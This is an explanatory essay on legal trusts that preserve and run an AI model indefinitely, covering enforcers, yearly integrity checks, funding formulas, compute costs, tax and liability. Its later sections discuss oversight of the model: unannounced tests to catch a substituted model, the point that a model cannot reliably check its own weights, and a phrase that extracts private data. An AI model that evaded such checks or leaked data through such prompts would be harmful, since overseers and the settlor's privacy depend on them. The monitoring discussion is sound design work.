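The Privy Council's *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026) concerned a businessman's family trusts, whose trustees needed the protectors' consent to distribute capital. In 2017 the trustees proposed to divide the property unequally between two branches of the family, but the protectors were unlikely to agree. One branch argued that the protectors could only check whether the proposal was lawful, while the other argued that they could reject even a reasonable proposal if they disagreed with it.

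Both Bermuda courts chose the narrow role, and the Privy Council unanimously reversed them in March 2026. The trust deeds gave the protectors a veto without saying how they should use it. In the judges' view, a person with such a power may use it as they think best, except where the deed or the general law limits them. As fiduciaries, these protectors could not profit from their powers, let a conflict of interest affect them, or use them for an improper purpose, but they could consider whether a proposal was a good idea.

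The ruling does not discuss enforcers, but it would probably apply if a settlor gave her enforcer a veto over, for example, moving the model to another hosting company. If the terms did not explain how to use the veto, the enforcer could block a lawful move because the new company seemed unreliable. The Privy Council is the final court of appeal for both Cayman and Bermuda (Cayman Compass, *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman's trusts*, 2026), so the ruling carries great weight in both places. Judges in Delaware and South Dakota can consider it but do not have to follow it.

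The Privy Council's ruling should not apply to the basic duty to enforce the trust. A South Dakota enforcer must enforce the purpose "as set forth in the governing instrument", and a Cayman enforcer must normally act responsibly to see that the trustee carries out the trust properly. An enforcer who decides that the model is not worth running cannot rely on the ruling to excuse doing nothing when the trustee switches the model off.

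The judges also noted that the protectors could give up their powers permanently. They thought this supported the wider role, since nobody would expect a protector to be free to abandon the job of checking legality. The settlor should not let her enforcer abandon enforcement either. The Privy Council did not regard the risk of deadlock as a reason to limit the protectors, but a long argument over a hosting contract could leave the model without hosting. Any veto should therefore have a deadline, such as 14 days, after which the trustee can go ahead.

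### The yearly technical check

An enforcer who cannot tell whether the model is working can make little use of legal powers. The statutes do not require a technical inspection, so the settlor has to set one out in the trust's terms. At least once a year, the enforcer should check the stored files, the model's output, the service to users and the trust's spending.

Checking the files is easy. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can calculate its fingerprint in less than five minutes.

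The enforcer will find it harder to confirm that the trustee still has the files. The correct fingerprints are in Schedule 1, so a trustee that had lost every copy could still write them into its report. To prevent this, the enforcer can keep a separate copy of the files and choose a new random number each year. The trustee then has to calculate a fingerprint for the random number followed by the file, which it cannot do without the file. The enforcer does the same calculation and compares the results. A trustee with only one surviving copy could still produce the answers for all three copies, so the enforcer or an agent should also visit one storage site each year and run the check there.

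The fingerprint method may become insecure over a century, so the enforcer should have new fingerprints made with a better method while the old one is still reliable. The enforcer should also occasionally load the model from each stored copy, because an encrypted file can pass every fingerprint check and still be useless if somebody has lost the password.

To check the model's output, the enforcer runs the tests in Schedule 3 and counts how often the model's most probable next word matches the recorded answer. A longer test is more likely to catch a copy that falls short of the settlor's standard. Suppose a compressed copy matches the original 97.5% of the time across all the conversations she cares about, just below her 98% standard. If the matches are independent, the copy has about an 18% chance of passing a test of 1,000 words and less than a 0.1% chance of passing one of 10,000 words.

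The enforcer should run some of these tests unannounced, through the same website or program that ordinary users use. Otherwise the trustee could keep the original model for inspections and give users a cheaper one. These unannounced tests also measure how quickly the service responds. The sample clause allows seven days to respond, so one test a month would show whether the trustee is meeting its duty.

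The spending check is partly ordinary accounting. The enforcer compares the bills with the amount of computing the model used, looks for payments to companies connected with the trustee, and finds out whether another host would charge much less. Spending far less than expected deserves as much attention as overspending, because it may mean the trustee has stopped doing some of the work.

### A committee with staggered terms

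Few people could do all of this well. Almost any system administrator can check fingerprints, but designing tests for a compressed model requires someone who understands machine learning. An accountant would be better at reading the bills, and a lawyer at deciding when to sue. The enforcer can hire experts, but they need to know enough to ask those experts the right questions.

A committee of three would suit a well-funded trust. It might include an engineer, a lawyer or accountant, and someone who regularly uses the model. If the trust starts in 2030, their first terms could end in 2032, 2034 and 2036, with later terms lasting six years. One term would then end every two years, so a new member would always join two people who already knew the trust. The committee would make 50 such appointments in its first century.

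The two remaining members could choose a replacement. If they did not choose one within 60 days, an outside organisation, such as a software museum or a university's computer science department, could do so instead. Neither the trustee nor anyone who would receive the money if the trust ended should have a vote.

The committee also needs voting rules. In South Dakota, a majority of the enforcers can act unless the trust's terms say otherwise. Delaware's 2026 amendments keep majority voting for three or more people but require both to agree when there are only two. If one of the committee's three members died, either survivor could block a lawsuit until someone filled the vacancy.

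The settlor can avoid this by letting any single member demand information or apply to the court, while requiring all three to agree before they excuse a breach or consent to a change in the trust. This may lead to some unnecessary applications, but it is much safer than requiring two votes to investigate why a model has stopped running. Under Delaware's default rules, a member who joins the committee as a favour and never participates can still be liable for failing to try to prevent a breach.

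### How enforcement could fail

An enforcer can become too close to the trustee. They may work together for decades, and a professional enforcer may depend on the trust company for other business. If a STAR trust's only enforcer does nothing, its beneficiaries cannot sue the trustee themselves. An article on Mondaq is therefore too generous in attributing criticism of the STAR enforcer as ineffective to a limited understanding of the role. A Delaware trust carries a similar risk if its enforcer has exclusive standing.

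Cayman law has two protections against this. A trustee, another enforcer or anyone the trust's terms authorise can sue an enforcer who neglects a duty. The law on theft also treats the trust's property as belonging to others, even though a trust for a model has no human beneficiary. A trustee and enforcer who dishonestly divided the fund between them therefore could not defend a theft charge by arguing that the money belonged to nobody else.

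Over a longer period, people may lose interest. By 2130 nobody alive will have known the settlor, and her model may seem obsolete. Making descendants the enforcers, as Delaware allows, provides a supply of people but does not ensure that they care. If they are also due to receive the remaining money, they would profit by letting the trust fail. An organisation that preserves old software is a better choice, because it is more likely to have staff who understand the job and a professional reason to do it.

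The trustee could also publish a short report each year with the latest test results. If no report appeared, a user or researcher might notice and contact the enforcer or, in Delaware, perhaps petition the court.

An enforcer might also agree to end the trust. The heirs might bribe the enforcer with a share of the fund, for example. An enforcer who sees that an obsolete model has only one visitor a year might also think, in good faith, that the money would do more good elsewhere.

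South Dakota's statute gives an enforcer very broad power to "consent to, waive, or object to any matter" concerning the trust. The duty to enforce the stated purpose should stop an enforcer from using this power to close a trust that still works, but that section of the statute does not specify who can sue the enforcer. The settlor should therefore name a separate protector with the right to object, so that the person who can change the trust is not also the only one who can challenge the change.

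Delaware limits agreements of this kind. Under the section reproduced in Justia's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), no one may alter or eliminate a trust's purpose except through that section or a consent procedure in another. The consent procedure is available only while the settlor is alive, according to a Plural Policy summary of the 2025 bill. After the settlor dies, the trustee and enforcer can still agree on many administrative matters, but should not be able to abolish the purpose by themselves. In Cayman, if a STAR trust becomes impracticable or obsolete and its terms do not provide for reform, the trustee must go to court.

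### Could an AI system be the enforcer or trustee?

If human enforcers lose interest, an AI system might seem a good replacement because it could check the files every day and would not retire. The model itself might even seem the natural choice, since the trust exists to keep it running.

Current law would almost certainly not allow either appointment. The Delaware and Cayman statutes call an enforcer a "person", and Bermuda's refers to "persons" whom the trust's terms appoint. The law treats a company as a person, but not software. South Dakota's section on enforcers doesn't use the word, but it requires the enforcer to be a fiduciary and entitles the enforcer to compensation. A court could not order an AI system to pay damages, and the system could not own its compensation.

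The same problem prevents an AI system from being a trustee. Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that AI should do only operational work for human trustees, such as keeping records and analysing investments. He is replying to scholars who would give AI a larger role. Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee, with help from human protectors, and would be cheaper and more consistent than a person. Zhaoyi Li proposes that AI could take on fiduciary duties in companies while a human stays involved. Aleksei Gudkov compares AI to a "quasi-person" that could have a fiduciary relationship with someone who chose to create one.

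Brown's best argument against AI trustees is that a trustee must be able to answer for mistakes. Even an AI that reasons correctly would leave the beneficiaries with no one to sue. His argument that the work needs human judgment is less convincing. He cites, for example, *Lloyds Bank v Duker*, in which a man was entitled to 46/80 of a trust's shares in a hotel company. Those shares would have given him control of the company, making them worth more than 46/80 of the total, so the court required the trustees to sell all the shares and divide the money. Brown considers this sort of reasoning beyond current AI, but today's models can easily explain why a controlling stake is worth more.

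A trust can give an AI system much of the control without making it a legal person. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) describes a proposal by Murphy and his law partner David Hirsch to train an AI system on a settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, so that after her death it could predict what she would have wanted. A limited liability company would be the legal trustee, and its rules could require its human manager to follow the AI system's instructions.

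Murphy also suggests weaker versions, in which the system only advises a human trustee or shares decisions with one. He compares the system to a living version of a letter of wishes, the informal guidance that settlors often leave for trustees. He gives the example of Joseph Pulitzer, who wanted his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons beyond profit. The paper started to lose money after his death, and the trustees and courts had to guess what he would have wanted. A settlor's heirs may have to make a similar guess about an expensive model that hardly anyone uses.

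The system could help an enforcer decide whether a compressed copy would have satisfied the settlor. But its answers would be predictions, and they would become less reliable as circumstances moved further from anything she had written about. The system would also be another model that somebody had to preserve. If the company's manager must obey it, its errors could directly affect decisions about the trust. Allowing the manager to refuse would keep a human in control, but the trust would still need to find a good manager.

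A more basic problem with making the preserved model its own enforcer is that it could not act if the trustee switched it off, which is when an enforcer is most needed. It would also be poorly placed to detect changes to its weights, because the altered model would have to do the checking. The enforcer's duty is also to the trust's purpose, which may differ from any interests the model has.

A separate AI system could still do much of the routine work, such as running the monthly tests, comparing bills and drafting a letter to the trustee when something looks wrong. A person or company would receive the results and remain responsible for acting on them. They should also repeat some of the checks with different software, especially if the trustee uses the same AI system to run the model and write its reports.

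## Working out how much money the trust needs

An enforcer can only insist on work that the trust can afford. To decide how much money to put in the trust, the settlor needs to estimate the first year's bills, how fast they will change, and what the investments will earn.

### The formula for a cost that never ends

For a yearly cost with no end date, the calculation is short:

> fund = next year's cost ÷ (real return − real cost growth)

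The real return is what remains after inflation, tax and investment fees. The formula follows from the need for the fund to grow as fast as the bills, even after paying them each year, or it will eventually fall behind. If costs are flat after inflation, the trustee can spend the whole real return. If they rise by 1% a year after inflation, the trustee has to save enough for the fund to grow by 1% too, which is one reason to choose a place with no accumulation rule.

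Suppose the real return is 3% and the trust costs a flat $40,000 a year. The fund must be $40,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.33 million. Now suppose $25,000 of the cost is computing, which gets 10% cheaper every year, and $15,000 is pay for the trustee and enforcer, which stays flat. Computing then requires $25,000 ÷ (0.03 + 0.10), or about $192,000, and pay requires $500,000, for a total of about $692,000. If computing costs instead rise by 1% a year, computing requires $1.25 million and the total is $1.75 million.

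The formula has no answer if costs grow at least as fast as the fund's return, because no fund is then large enough. When the two rates are close, a small error in either greatly changes the amount needed. With a 3% return, a cost that grows by 2% a year needs twice the fund of one that grows by 1%. A fund too small to last forever can still last for years. At the same 3% return, $500,000 would pay a flat $40,000 a year for about 16 years.

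Trustees' fees are easy to count twice. A fee charged as a percentage of the fund reduces the return, while a fixed fee belongs with the costs.

### What storing and running a model costs in 2026

Storage is cheap. The Medical College of Wisconsin charges its researchers $100 a year for each terabyte of ordinary storage and planned a $50 archive service for late 2026, according to MCW Research Computing's *New archive storage offering and price update* (2026). Three copies of a 140-gigabyte model would cost $42 a year at the $100 rate. A trustee could not buy at a college's internal price, but even five times that price would be only about $200 a year.

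The people cost far more than the storage. Their fees vary widely, so the fees below are assumptions that a settlor should replace with real quotations. If an engineer spends ten hours a year checking the copies at $150 an hour, and the trustee, enforcer and accountant together charge $15,000 a year, a trust that only stores files costs $16,700 a year. At a 3% return it needs about $557,000, of which less than $7,000 is for storage.

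An engineer could run the same model on one machine by compressing it to about 35 gigabytes, which fits easily on one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the transaction price at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. Renting one H100 around the clock would cost about $24,000 a year at the transaction price or $31,000 at the advertised price. Rent normally covers electricity, cooling and replacing broken hardware. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed an H100 for as little as 16 cents an hour, but the cheapest offer on a given day is not a sound basis for a perpetual budget.

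Owning a machine could be much cheaper. If a suitable workstation costs $15,000 and lasts five years, the trustee must set aside $3,000 a year to replace it. A machine that draws 700 watts continuously uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $920 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But somebody has to house the machine, repair it and notice when it fails. Either way, the trust needs an engineer to update the surrounding software and keep attackers out. A modest allowance for that work is $10,000 a year.

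The trust also doesn't need to rent a chip continuously if its terms allow a delay. The sample clause gives the trustee seven days to respond to a request, so the trustee could rent one only when somebody wants to use the model. A hundred hours a year would cost about $350 at the advertised price.

A very large model, with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte of memory and needs about eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives B200 prices from two indexes for early December. The index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing, was $8.92 an hour, and the one from the research firm SemiAnalysis was $6.62. At those prices, eight chips would cost between $464,000 and $625,000 a year.

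Prices for whole data centres support that range. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million a year per megawatt. A server with eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so its share would be up to about $560,000 a year. Contracts of five years or longer cost only $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt, or roughly $136,000 to $262,000 for one server. The buyers on those longer contracts are companies like Microsoft, and a trust that wants a single server is unlikely to get the same terms. Electricity is a small part of the rent, at about $18,000 a year for 14 kilowatts at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

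Continuous service also needs engineers who can respond at night, and a public service needs protection from attackers. The table includes $300,000 a year for both and uses the lower B200 price. The fund sizes assume a 3% real return.

| | Stored files only | Small model on one rented chip | Very large model on eight rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | $200 | $200 | $1,500 |
| Computing, with electricity and hardware | None | $24,000 | $464,000 |
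| Engineers and security | $1,500 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Trustee, enforcer and accountant | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Total for the first year | $16,700 | $49,200 | $825,500 |
| Fund if all costs stay flat | $557,000 | $1.64 million | $27.5 million |
| Fund if storage and computing fall 10% a year | $552,000 | $1.02 million | $15.6 million |
| Fund if storage and computing rise 1% a year | $560,000 | $2.04 million | $35.3 million |

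This budget covers only one server for the large model, so the service stops whenever that server does. A second server would raise the amount the trust needs by about $15 million if its rent stayed flat.

### Will computing keep getting cheaper?

The price of computing makes little difference to a trust that only stores files, but it can double the fund needed for the two that run a model. Evidence from 2026 doesn't support assuming that this price will fall steadily. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose during the year while the price of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for, fell sharply. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

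A trustee who runs a private copy of the model pays the full rent for the chips. The trustee can pay by the token instead only if a commercial host offers the same model. This may be much cheaper while the model is popular, because the host spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. But hosts tend to drop models that few people use, and the settlor's model will eventually be one of them.

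Prices rose for old chips as well as new ones. The H100 was about four years old when its rent climbed 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour, according to a Korean news report from September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get newer chips were renting old ones instead. On 1 October the hosting company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

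TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item, reports that between May and November the spot rent for an Nvidia B200 rose 28%, while the price of a 24-month contract rose 14%. A trustee could get some protection from such rises by signing for two years at a time, but would risk overpaying if prices then fell.

Rental rates may already be falling. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. But the index firms that Сизов cites saw only a small dip after new American restrictions on Chinese customers, and both B200 indexes were still well above their levels of three months earlier.

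The size of the fund depends mainly on how computing prices move over the next two or three decades, so the trust can afford a shortage at the start if prices then resume falling. For the trust with $25,000 of computing costs, a permanent fall in prices of 10% a year reduced the fund for computing from $833,000 to $192,000. The fund must be about $264,000 if prices stay level for five years before they begin to fall, about $242,000 if they fall for 20 years and then stop, and about $566,000 if they fall for only five years and then stop.

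The decline may also stop helping a small trust before chips stop improving. Once the cheapest chip for rent is far more powerful than the model needs, further improvements save money only if the trustee can rent part of a chip.

### Earlier attempts to pay once for permanent storage

Libraries have already tried to endow digital files. In 2010 Princeton University began to offer its researchers permanent storage for a single payment. Goldstein and Ratliff (2010), in *DataSpace*, explain the price. If a disk costs C, disks get cheaper by a fraction D each year, and the university replaces them every R years, the total cost of storage forever is:

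> total = C ÷ (1 − (1 − D)^R)

Princeton assumed that prices would fall by 20% a year and that disks would last four years, so buying and replacing disks forever would cost about 1.7 times the first purchase. A gigabyte of disk space that cost $1.81 at first would therefore cost $3.07 in total. Backup tapes added $2.40, and Princeton rounded the sum up to $6. The calculation was cautious because it ignored interest on the money, but it also excluded staff and buildings, which other budgets covered.

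Goldstein and Ratliff called 20% conservative. Within each type of disk, their own purchases had become only 16% or 17% cheaper a year, and they expected to make up the difference by moving to new types. At 10% a year, the same method gives $7.66, which is more than Princeton charged.

David Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford, was sceptical from the start. In his own model, the endowment also earned interest. In *Talk at FAST BoF* (2014), he reports that storing three copies of a terabyte needed about $1,000 if disk prices fell by 30% to 40% a year, as they had for three decades. The sum rose quickly when prices fell by less than 20% a year, and it had doubled at 10%. In late 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disks. The price of storage almost doubled, and more than two years later it was still far above where it would otherwise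 have been.

Something similar is happening now because AI data centres are buying so much memory and storage. The disk maker Western Digital had nearly sold out its 2026 production, and a four-terabyte drive cost $240, according to Gear Live (2026). StoredBits' *Hard Drive Prices Increase 40%-60% in Months* reports that one 24-terabyte drive went from about $239 to $499.

These prices allow a rough test of Princeton's assumption that disk prices fall 20% a year. Rosenthal recalls that a shop was selling disks for $50 a terabyte when Princeton launched its service. At 20% a year, the price would have fallen to about $1.40 by 2026. The 24-terabyte drive cost about $10 a terabyte before the shortage, an average fall of roughly 10% a year, and $21 after it, a fall of roughly 5% a year. At those rates, Princeton's formula requires three to five times the cost of the first disks instead of 1.7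 times.

Some universities no longer budget for falling storage prices. Stanford University IT tells users of one storage service to expect price increases of 3% to 3.5% a year, which is close to flat after inflation. The Medical College of Wisconsin raised its ordinary rate from $80 to $100 a terabyte in 2026.

A new repository replaced Princeton's DataSpace in April 2024, according to Princeton University Library's *About Princeton's Research Data Repository*. The university had promised from the start to move the files if it could no longer support the system, so the replacement does not necessarily mean that anything was lost. But that promise depended on a rich institution that expected to exist long enough to keep it.

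Goldstein and Ratliff argued that Princeton's staff cost per gigabyte would fall even as salaries rose, because each employee would look after more data every year. A trust for a single model can't spread its salaries in this way. If pay for the small model's engineer, trustee and enforcer rises by 1% a year after inflation, the fund needs $1.25 million to cover them instead of $833,000. AI may make the engineer much cheaper, but it would be unwise to count on similar savings for the trustee and enforcer, who have to accept legal responsibility.

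Arweave, a storage network that pays people around the world to keep copies of files, made a much more cautious assumption. According to Chainscore Labs, a software company, it assumes that storage gets cheaper by only 0.5% a year. Users pay in advance for 200 years of storage at current prices, and the payments go into an endowment, according to Permaweb Journal, a publication connected with the network. The two figures are consistent because, without interest, a cost that falls by 0.5% a year adds up over all future years to 200 times the first year's cost.

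Permaweb Journal reports that the network had not drawn on its endowment in nearly seven years. That is encouraging, but seven years is a short record for a network that promises to keep files for centuries. The endowment is also held in Arweave's own digital currency, so a collapse in the currency could ruin it even if disks became cheaper. Chainscore estimates a price of about $1 a gigabyte, so a spare copy of the 140-gigabyte model would cost around $140. A settlor could reasonably buy one to supplement the trustee's copies. Anyone can read files on the network, so she should encrypt private conversations before storing them there.

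Duke University takes a middle course. Duke Digital Repository's *Pricing for Storage in the DDR* lists extra storage at 28.2 cents a gigabyte per year, or $7.05 for "perpetual preservation", which is 25 times as much. The formula for an endless cost gives roughly the same multiple if the investment return exceeds cost growth by four percentage points. Duke's scheme is the best guide of the three for a trust because it doesn't depend on disk prices falling by a fifth every year or on a digital currency.

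### Income tax on a trust with no beneficiary

Tax can reduce the fund more than a shortage of disks can. An ordinary American trust can deduct the income it pays to beneficiaries, who then pay tax on it themselves, but a model files no tax return. In 1976, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered the same problem for pet trusts in Revenue Ruling 76-486. As Simmons explains, the IRS refused the deduction because nobody would be taxed on the money, but it let the trust pay at the rates for a married person filing separately because the trustee had not let the income build up.

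Congress later created a separate set of rates for trusts, and most commentators think purpose trusts must now use them. In 2026 the top federal rate of 37% starts at $16,000 of taxable income for a trust, compared with more than $640,000 for a single person. A further 3.8% tax on investment income can apply.

A purpose trust can still deduct some expenses. Simmons thinks the IRS must have meant to allow deductions for the trustee's and accountant's fees, and he suggests that an expense normally either preserves trust property or is taxable income for whoever receives it. A hosting bill would fit the second category because the hosting company pays tax on its revenue. The IRS could reply that individuals and trusts can generally deduct only the costs of earning income or managing property held to earn it, and a model that nobody pays to use earns no income.

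The trust needs more money if it can't deduct all of its spending. Suppose the trust for the small model receives $90,000 of interest in a year and spends $49,200. If it can deduct only the $15,000 for its trustee, enforcer and accountant, it pays about $12,700 more tax than if it can deduct the full $49,200. At a 3% return, the trust would need about another $420,000 to cover that extra tax every year.

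Inflation makes the problem worse because the tax applies to the whole return, including the part that only offsets inflation. If bonds pay 5.5% and inflation is 2.5%, the real return before tax is 3%. A 37% tax takes about two percentage points of that, leaving about 1%. The fund needed to pay $40,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, then rises from $1.33 million to more than $4 million.

The trustee can reduce the tax by holding mostly shares, since the trust pays tax on a gain only when it sells, normally at no more than 20% plus the 3.8% tax on investment income. If shares return 7% a year, the trust keeps about 2.8% after subtracting 2.5 points for inflation, one for the trustee's percentage fee and perhaps 0.7 for tax. Interest on municipal bonds is generally free of federal income tax, but these bonds usually pay less. A lawyer can often draft the trust so that the settlor pays its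 income tax personally until she dies, probably at a lower rate than the trust would pay.

Some pet owners name the animal's carer as a human beneficiary, so that the trust gets its deduction and the carer pays the tax. A settlor could do the same with an engineer who looks after a model, but the engineer would gain a beneficiary's rights against the trustee. The settlor may therefore have to choose between the deduction and a trust that nobody can interfere with.

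### Gift and estate tax

Putting money into the trust can also be taxable. In 2026 an American can give away or leave a total of $15 million before owing federal gift or estate tax, which is 40% of anything above that. The trust is not a charity, so the donor gets no charitable deduction. The donor also cannot use the yearly exemption for small gifts, because it requires a person who can enjoy the gift immediately.

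Most settlors with a small model will owe no federal tax of this kind. The $27.5 million fund for the very large model exceeds the exemption by $12.5 million. If the settlor made the gift while alive and had used none of her exemption, she would owe $5 million on top of the gift. If she left the money by will, her estate would pay the tax and would need nearly $36 million for $27.5 million to reach the trust. The lifetime gift costs less because the money used to pay gift tax is not itself taxed, but she normally has to live for three years after the gift to keep that advantage. Some states, including New York, have their own estate taxes with lower exemptions.

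### Why a fund with the right average return can still run out

The formula assumes a 3% return every year. Actual returns vary, and a fund that loses money early has less left to benefit from later gains, because it must keep paying its bills.

Suppose the $1.33 million fund pays a flat $40,000 at the end of each year. It loses 20%, 15% and 10% in its first three years and then earns about 5.2% a year for the next 27. Over the 30 years, its compound average return is exactly 3%, but only about $547,000 remains. If it then earns a steady 3%, it runs out 18 years later. If the same 30 returns come in reverse order, with the losses at the end, the fund has $1.75 million after 30 years and can continue indefinitely.

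A settlor should also ask whether an adviser is quoting a simple average return or a compound one, because the formula uses the compound return. An investment that gains 23% one year and loses 17% the next has a simple average return of 3%, but grows by only about 1% a year.

A fund sized using the correct average return still has no margin for poor returns. If returns vary at random around a compound average of 3%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (plausible for a mixture of shares and bonds), the $1.33 million fund has about a 56% chance of eventually running out. Doubling the fund to about $2.7 million reduces the risk to around 14%, and reducing it to 5% takes roughly $3.8 million. *Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage* used this kind of test for stored data, looking for the endowment that had a 98% chance of lasting 100 years. A settlor should ask her adviser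 for a similar simulation that varies costs as well as returns.

Putting in several times the basic sum is expensive, and it gives the heirs more reason to ask a court to cut the fund. Instead, the trustee can save money after a market crash by switching the model off. Unlike a pet, which still has to eat, a model can stay off for years without harm, provided that someone looks after the files. In the bad example, suppose the trustee stops paying the $25,000 for computing after the third year and spends only the $15,000 for people. At the later returns of 5.2%, the fund recovers its original value in about 18 years. The trustee could still run the model for users on request during that time, because renting a few hours of computing costs little.

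The terms should therefore specify when the trustee must economise. For example, they could require the trustee to switch from continuous service to service on request if the fund loses a fifth of its value after inflation. If the fund falls to the amount that storage alone requires, about $557,000 on the figures above, they could require the trustee to stop everything except storage and the yearly test. A trustee who waits much longer will be unable to guarantee that the files are kept.

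## Running, changing and ending the trust

Once the fund is in place, the trustee mostly stores the files, renews contracts, replaces machines and answers requests. Over a century it will also face events the settlor did not foresee, and the law limits how far it can depart from her instructions.

### Looking after the copies and the keys

Keeping the three copies in different countries protects them from fires and floods, but not from a mistake that affects every copy at once. Suppose the trustee has a 2% chance of losing any one copy in a given year, and replaces lost copies at the yearly check. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is less than 0.1% over a century. If one company stores all three copies and has a 0.5% chance each year of deleting the whole account, the chance of losing everything over a century rises to about 39%.

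In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the duplicate that UniSuper kept in a second location. Backups at another company helped the fund recover. A trustee should use at least two storage companies and keep one copy on disks with no network connection.

The trustee should encrypt the settlor's saved conversations, though the weights of an open model need no secrecy. If only one employee has the key, it may be lost when that employee leaves, but if ten people have it, one of them may leak it. Secret sharing reduces both risks. The key is a very large number. A computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives the trustee, the enforcer and a law firm one point each on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point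 alone reveals nothing about the key. The holders should test their points every year and create a new set whenever one of them leaves.

### Hosts, new machines and old software

A trust that rents one chip is too small a customer to negotiate much with a hosting company, so its best protection is being able to leave. It should store its permanent copies elsewhere, avoid paying years in advance, and make sure that at least two people receive the host's notices, because an expired bank card could stop the service as easily as a bankruptcy.

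If machines last five years, the trustee will move the model about 20 times in a century. Each time, the trustee should start from the Original Files, run the tests in Schedule 3, and keep the old machine running until the new one passes. Converting the last working copy instead would let small errors build up. If each conversion changed 0.5% of the model's most probable words and none of the changes cancelled out, about 90% would still match after 20 conversions, below the 98% in the sample clause.

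At some point the original software will no longer run on any machine the trustee can buy. One solution is an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one. Emulating a modern AI chip would be difficult, because manufacturers keep much of the design secret. It would be easier to store a simple program that runs the model on an ordinary processor, and emulate that processor. Suppose the original processor needed three seconds per word and the emulator is 100 times slower. A 500-word reply would take about 42 hours, which is within the seven days that the sample clause allows. Another solution is for a programmer to rewrite the software, as long as the new version's output passes the tests.

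The trustee will also have to fix security problems. Under the sample clause, it can change the software around the model but cannot retrain the model itself. Suppose someone discovers that a particular phrase makes the model reveal the settlor's private conversations. The trustee can block the phrase or move the conversations to a separate machine. But attackers will find other phrases, and the trustee cannot train the model to resist them. Eventually the only reliable defence may be to take the model off the internet and let people use it in a supervised room.

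The trustee has to make many of these judgments itself. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Discretion of trustee of purpose trust* (2026) gives it full discretion to interpret the purposes consistently with the trust's terms, unless those terms provide otherwise. The sample clause makes such an exception by letting the enforcer decide what counts as the Model.

### If the model harms someone

Suppose in 2060 the settlor's grandson asks the model how much of a medicine to take. Its training data ends in 2026, so it recommends twice the dose that doctors now consider safe. He takes it and ends up in hospital. At common law, he could sue the trustee personally, and the trustee could recover the cost from the trust if the trustee had acted properly. Many American states now hold a trustee personally liable to outsiders only if it was at fault, for example because it knew that the model's medical advice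 was out of date and did not warn users.

The settlor cannot remove this risk through the trust's terms. Under the Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025), those terms can limit the trustee's liability to "persons whose interests arise from that instrument", except for wilful misconduct. Such a clause could protect a trustee that had chosen an unreliable host, but it should not defeat the grandson's claim, because he is suing over an injury rather than anything the trust owes him.

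Having a separate company run the service, as in Facebook's trust for its Oversight Board, would help more. An injured user would then normally sue the company, while the main fund and stored copies stayed with the trustee. The company needs proper insurance, partly because a court may disregard the separation if the company has no means of paying for the harm it causes. Without a separate company, a $2 million judgment would wipe out the $1.64 million fund for the small model.

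A trustee that finds the risk too great may resign. If nobody else is willing to serve, the South Dakota Legislature's *Judicial designation of trustee* requires a court to name a new trustee, but the court would still need to find one willing to take the job.

### When the law orders the trustee to switch the model off

A settlor cannot require a trustee to break the law. If a court with authority over the trustee orders it to stop running the model, the enforcer has no case against the trustee for obeying. A trustee that deliberately disobeyed could face penalties for contempt of court, and a clause excusing the disobedience would probably not protect it, because this looks like wilful misconduct.

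The same applies to laws passed after the trust begins. By August 2026, American officials had drafted a framework for measuring models' cybersecurity abilities that could limit which models the public can use (Wright, *Trump Admin Has the Concept of a Plan for AI Safety Rules*, 2026). The framework concerns the release of powerful new models, so it is unlikely to affect a small model that is already public, but a later law might.

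A nervous trustee may read an order too broadly. An order to stop offering a model to the public may still allow private use, and an order to stop running it may still allow storage. The trustee should comply first, since pausing the model does not damage it, and then find out exactly what the order covers and whether an appeal is worthwhile.

The settlor can authorise spending on that appeal. Mary Latimer did something similar in 1924, when she created a trust to maintain two burial lots in Wilmington, Delaware. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust* (2013), its terms directed the trustee to save spare income for replacing the fence and monuments, fighting any attempt to condemn the land, and moving the bodies if that fight failed. A trust for a model could similarly save for new hardware, legal defence and a move to another country where the model was legal.

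### Is it safe to run an AI system forever with so little supervision?

Even if no law forbids it, a perpetual duty to run an AI system may be unwise. Nobody may fully understand the model's faults when the trust begins, and the trustee cannot correct them by retraining. The people who tested the model will die, and attackers will have much better tools in 2080 than its designers had. A company usually stops offering a model when customers leave, but this trust exists to keep paying to run the model without them.

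The danger depends on what the model can do. An open-weight model from 2026 that answers typed questions from a dozen relatives adds almost no risk, because anyone else can download the same files. A much more capable model that can send messages, run code or spend the trust's money could do harm for months before the enforcer's yearly check, so nobody should create an unconditional duty to run one.

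The duty can be conditional, however. A lawyer could add these paragraphs to the sample clause:

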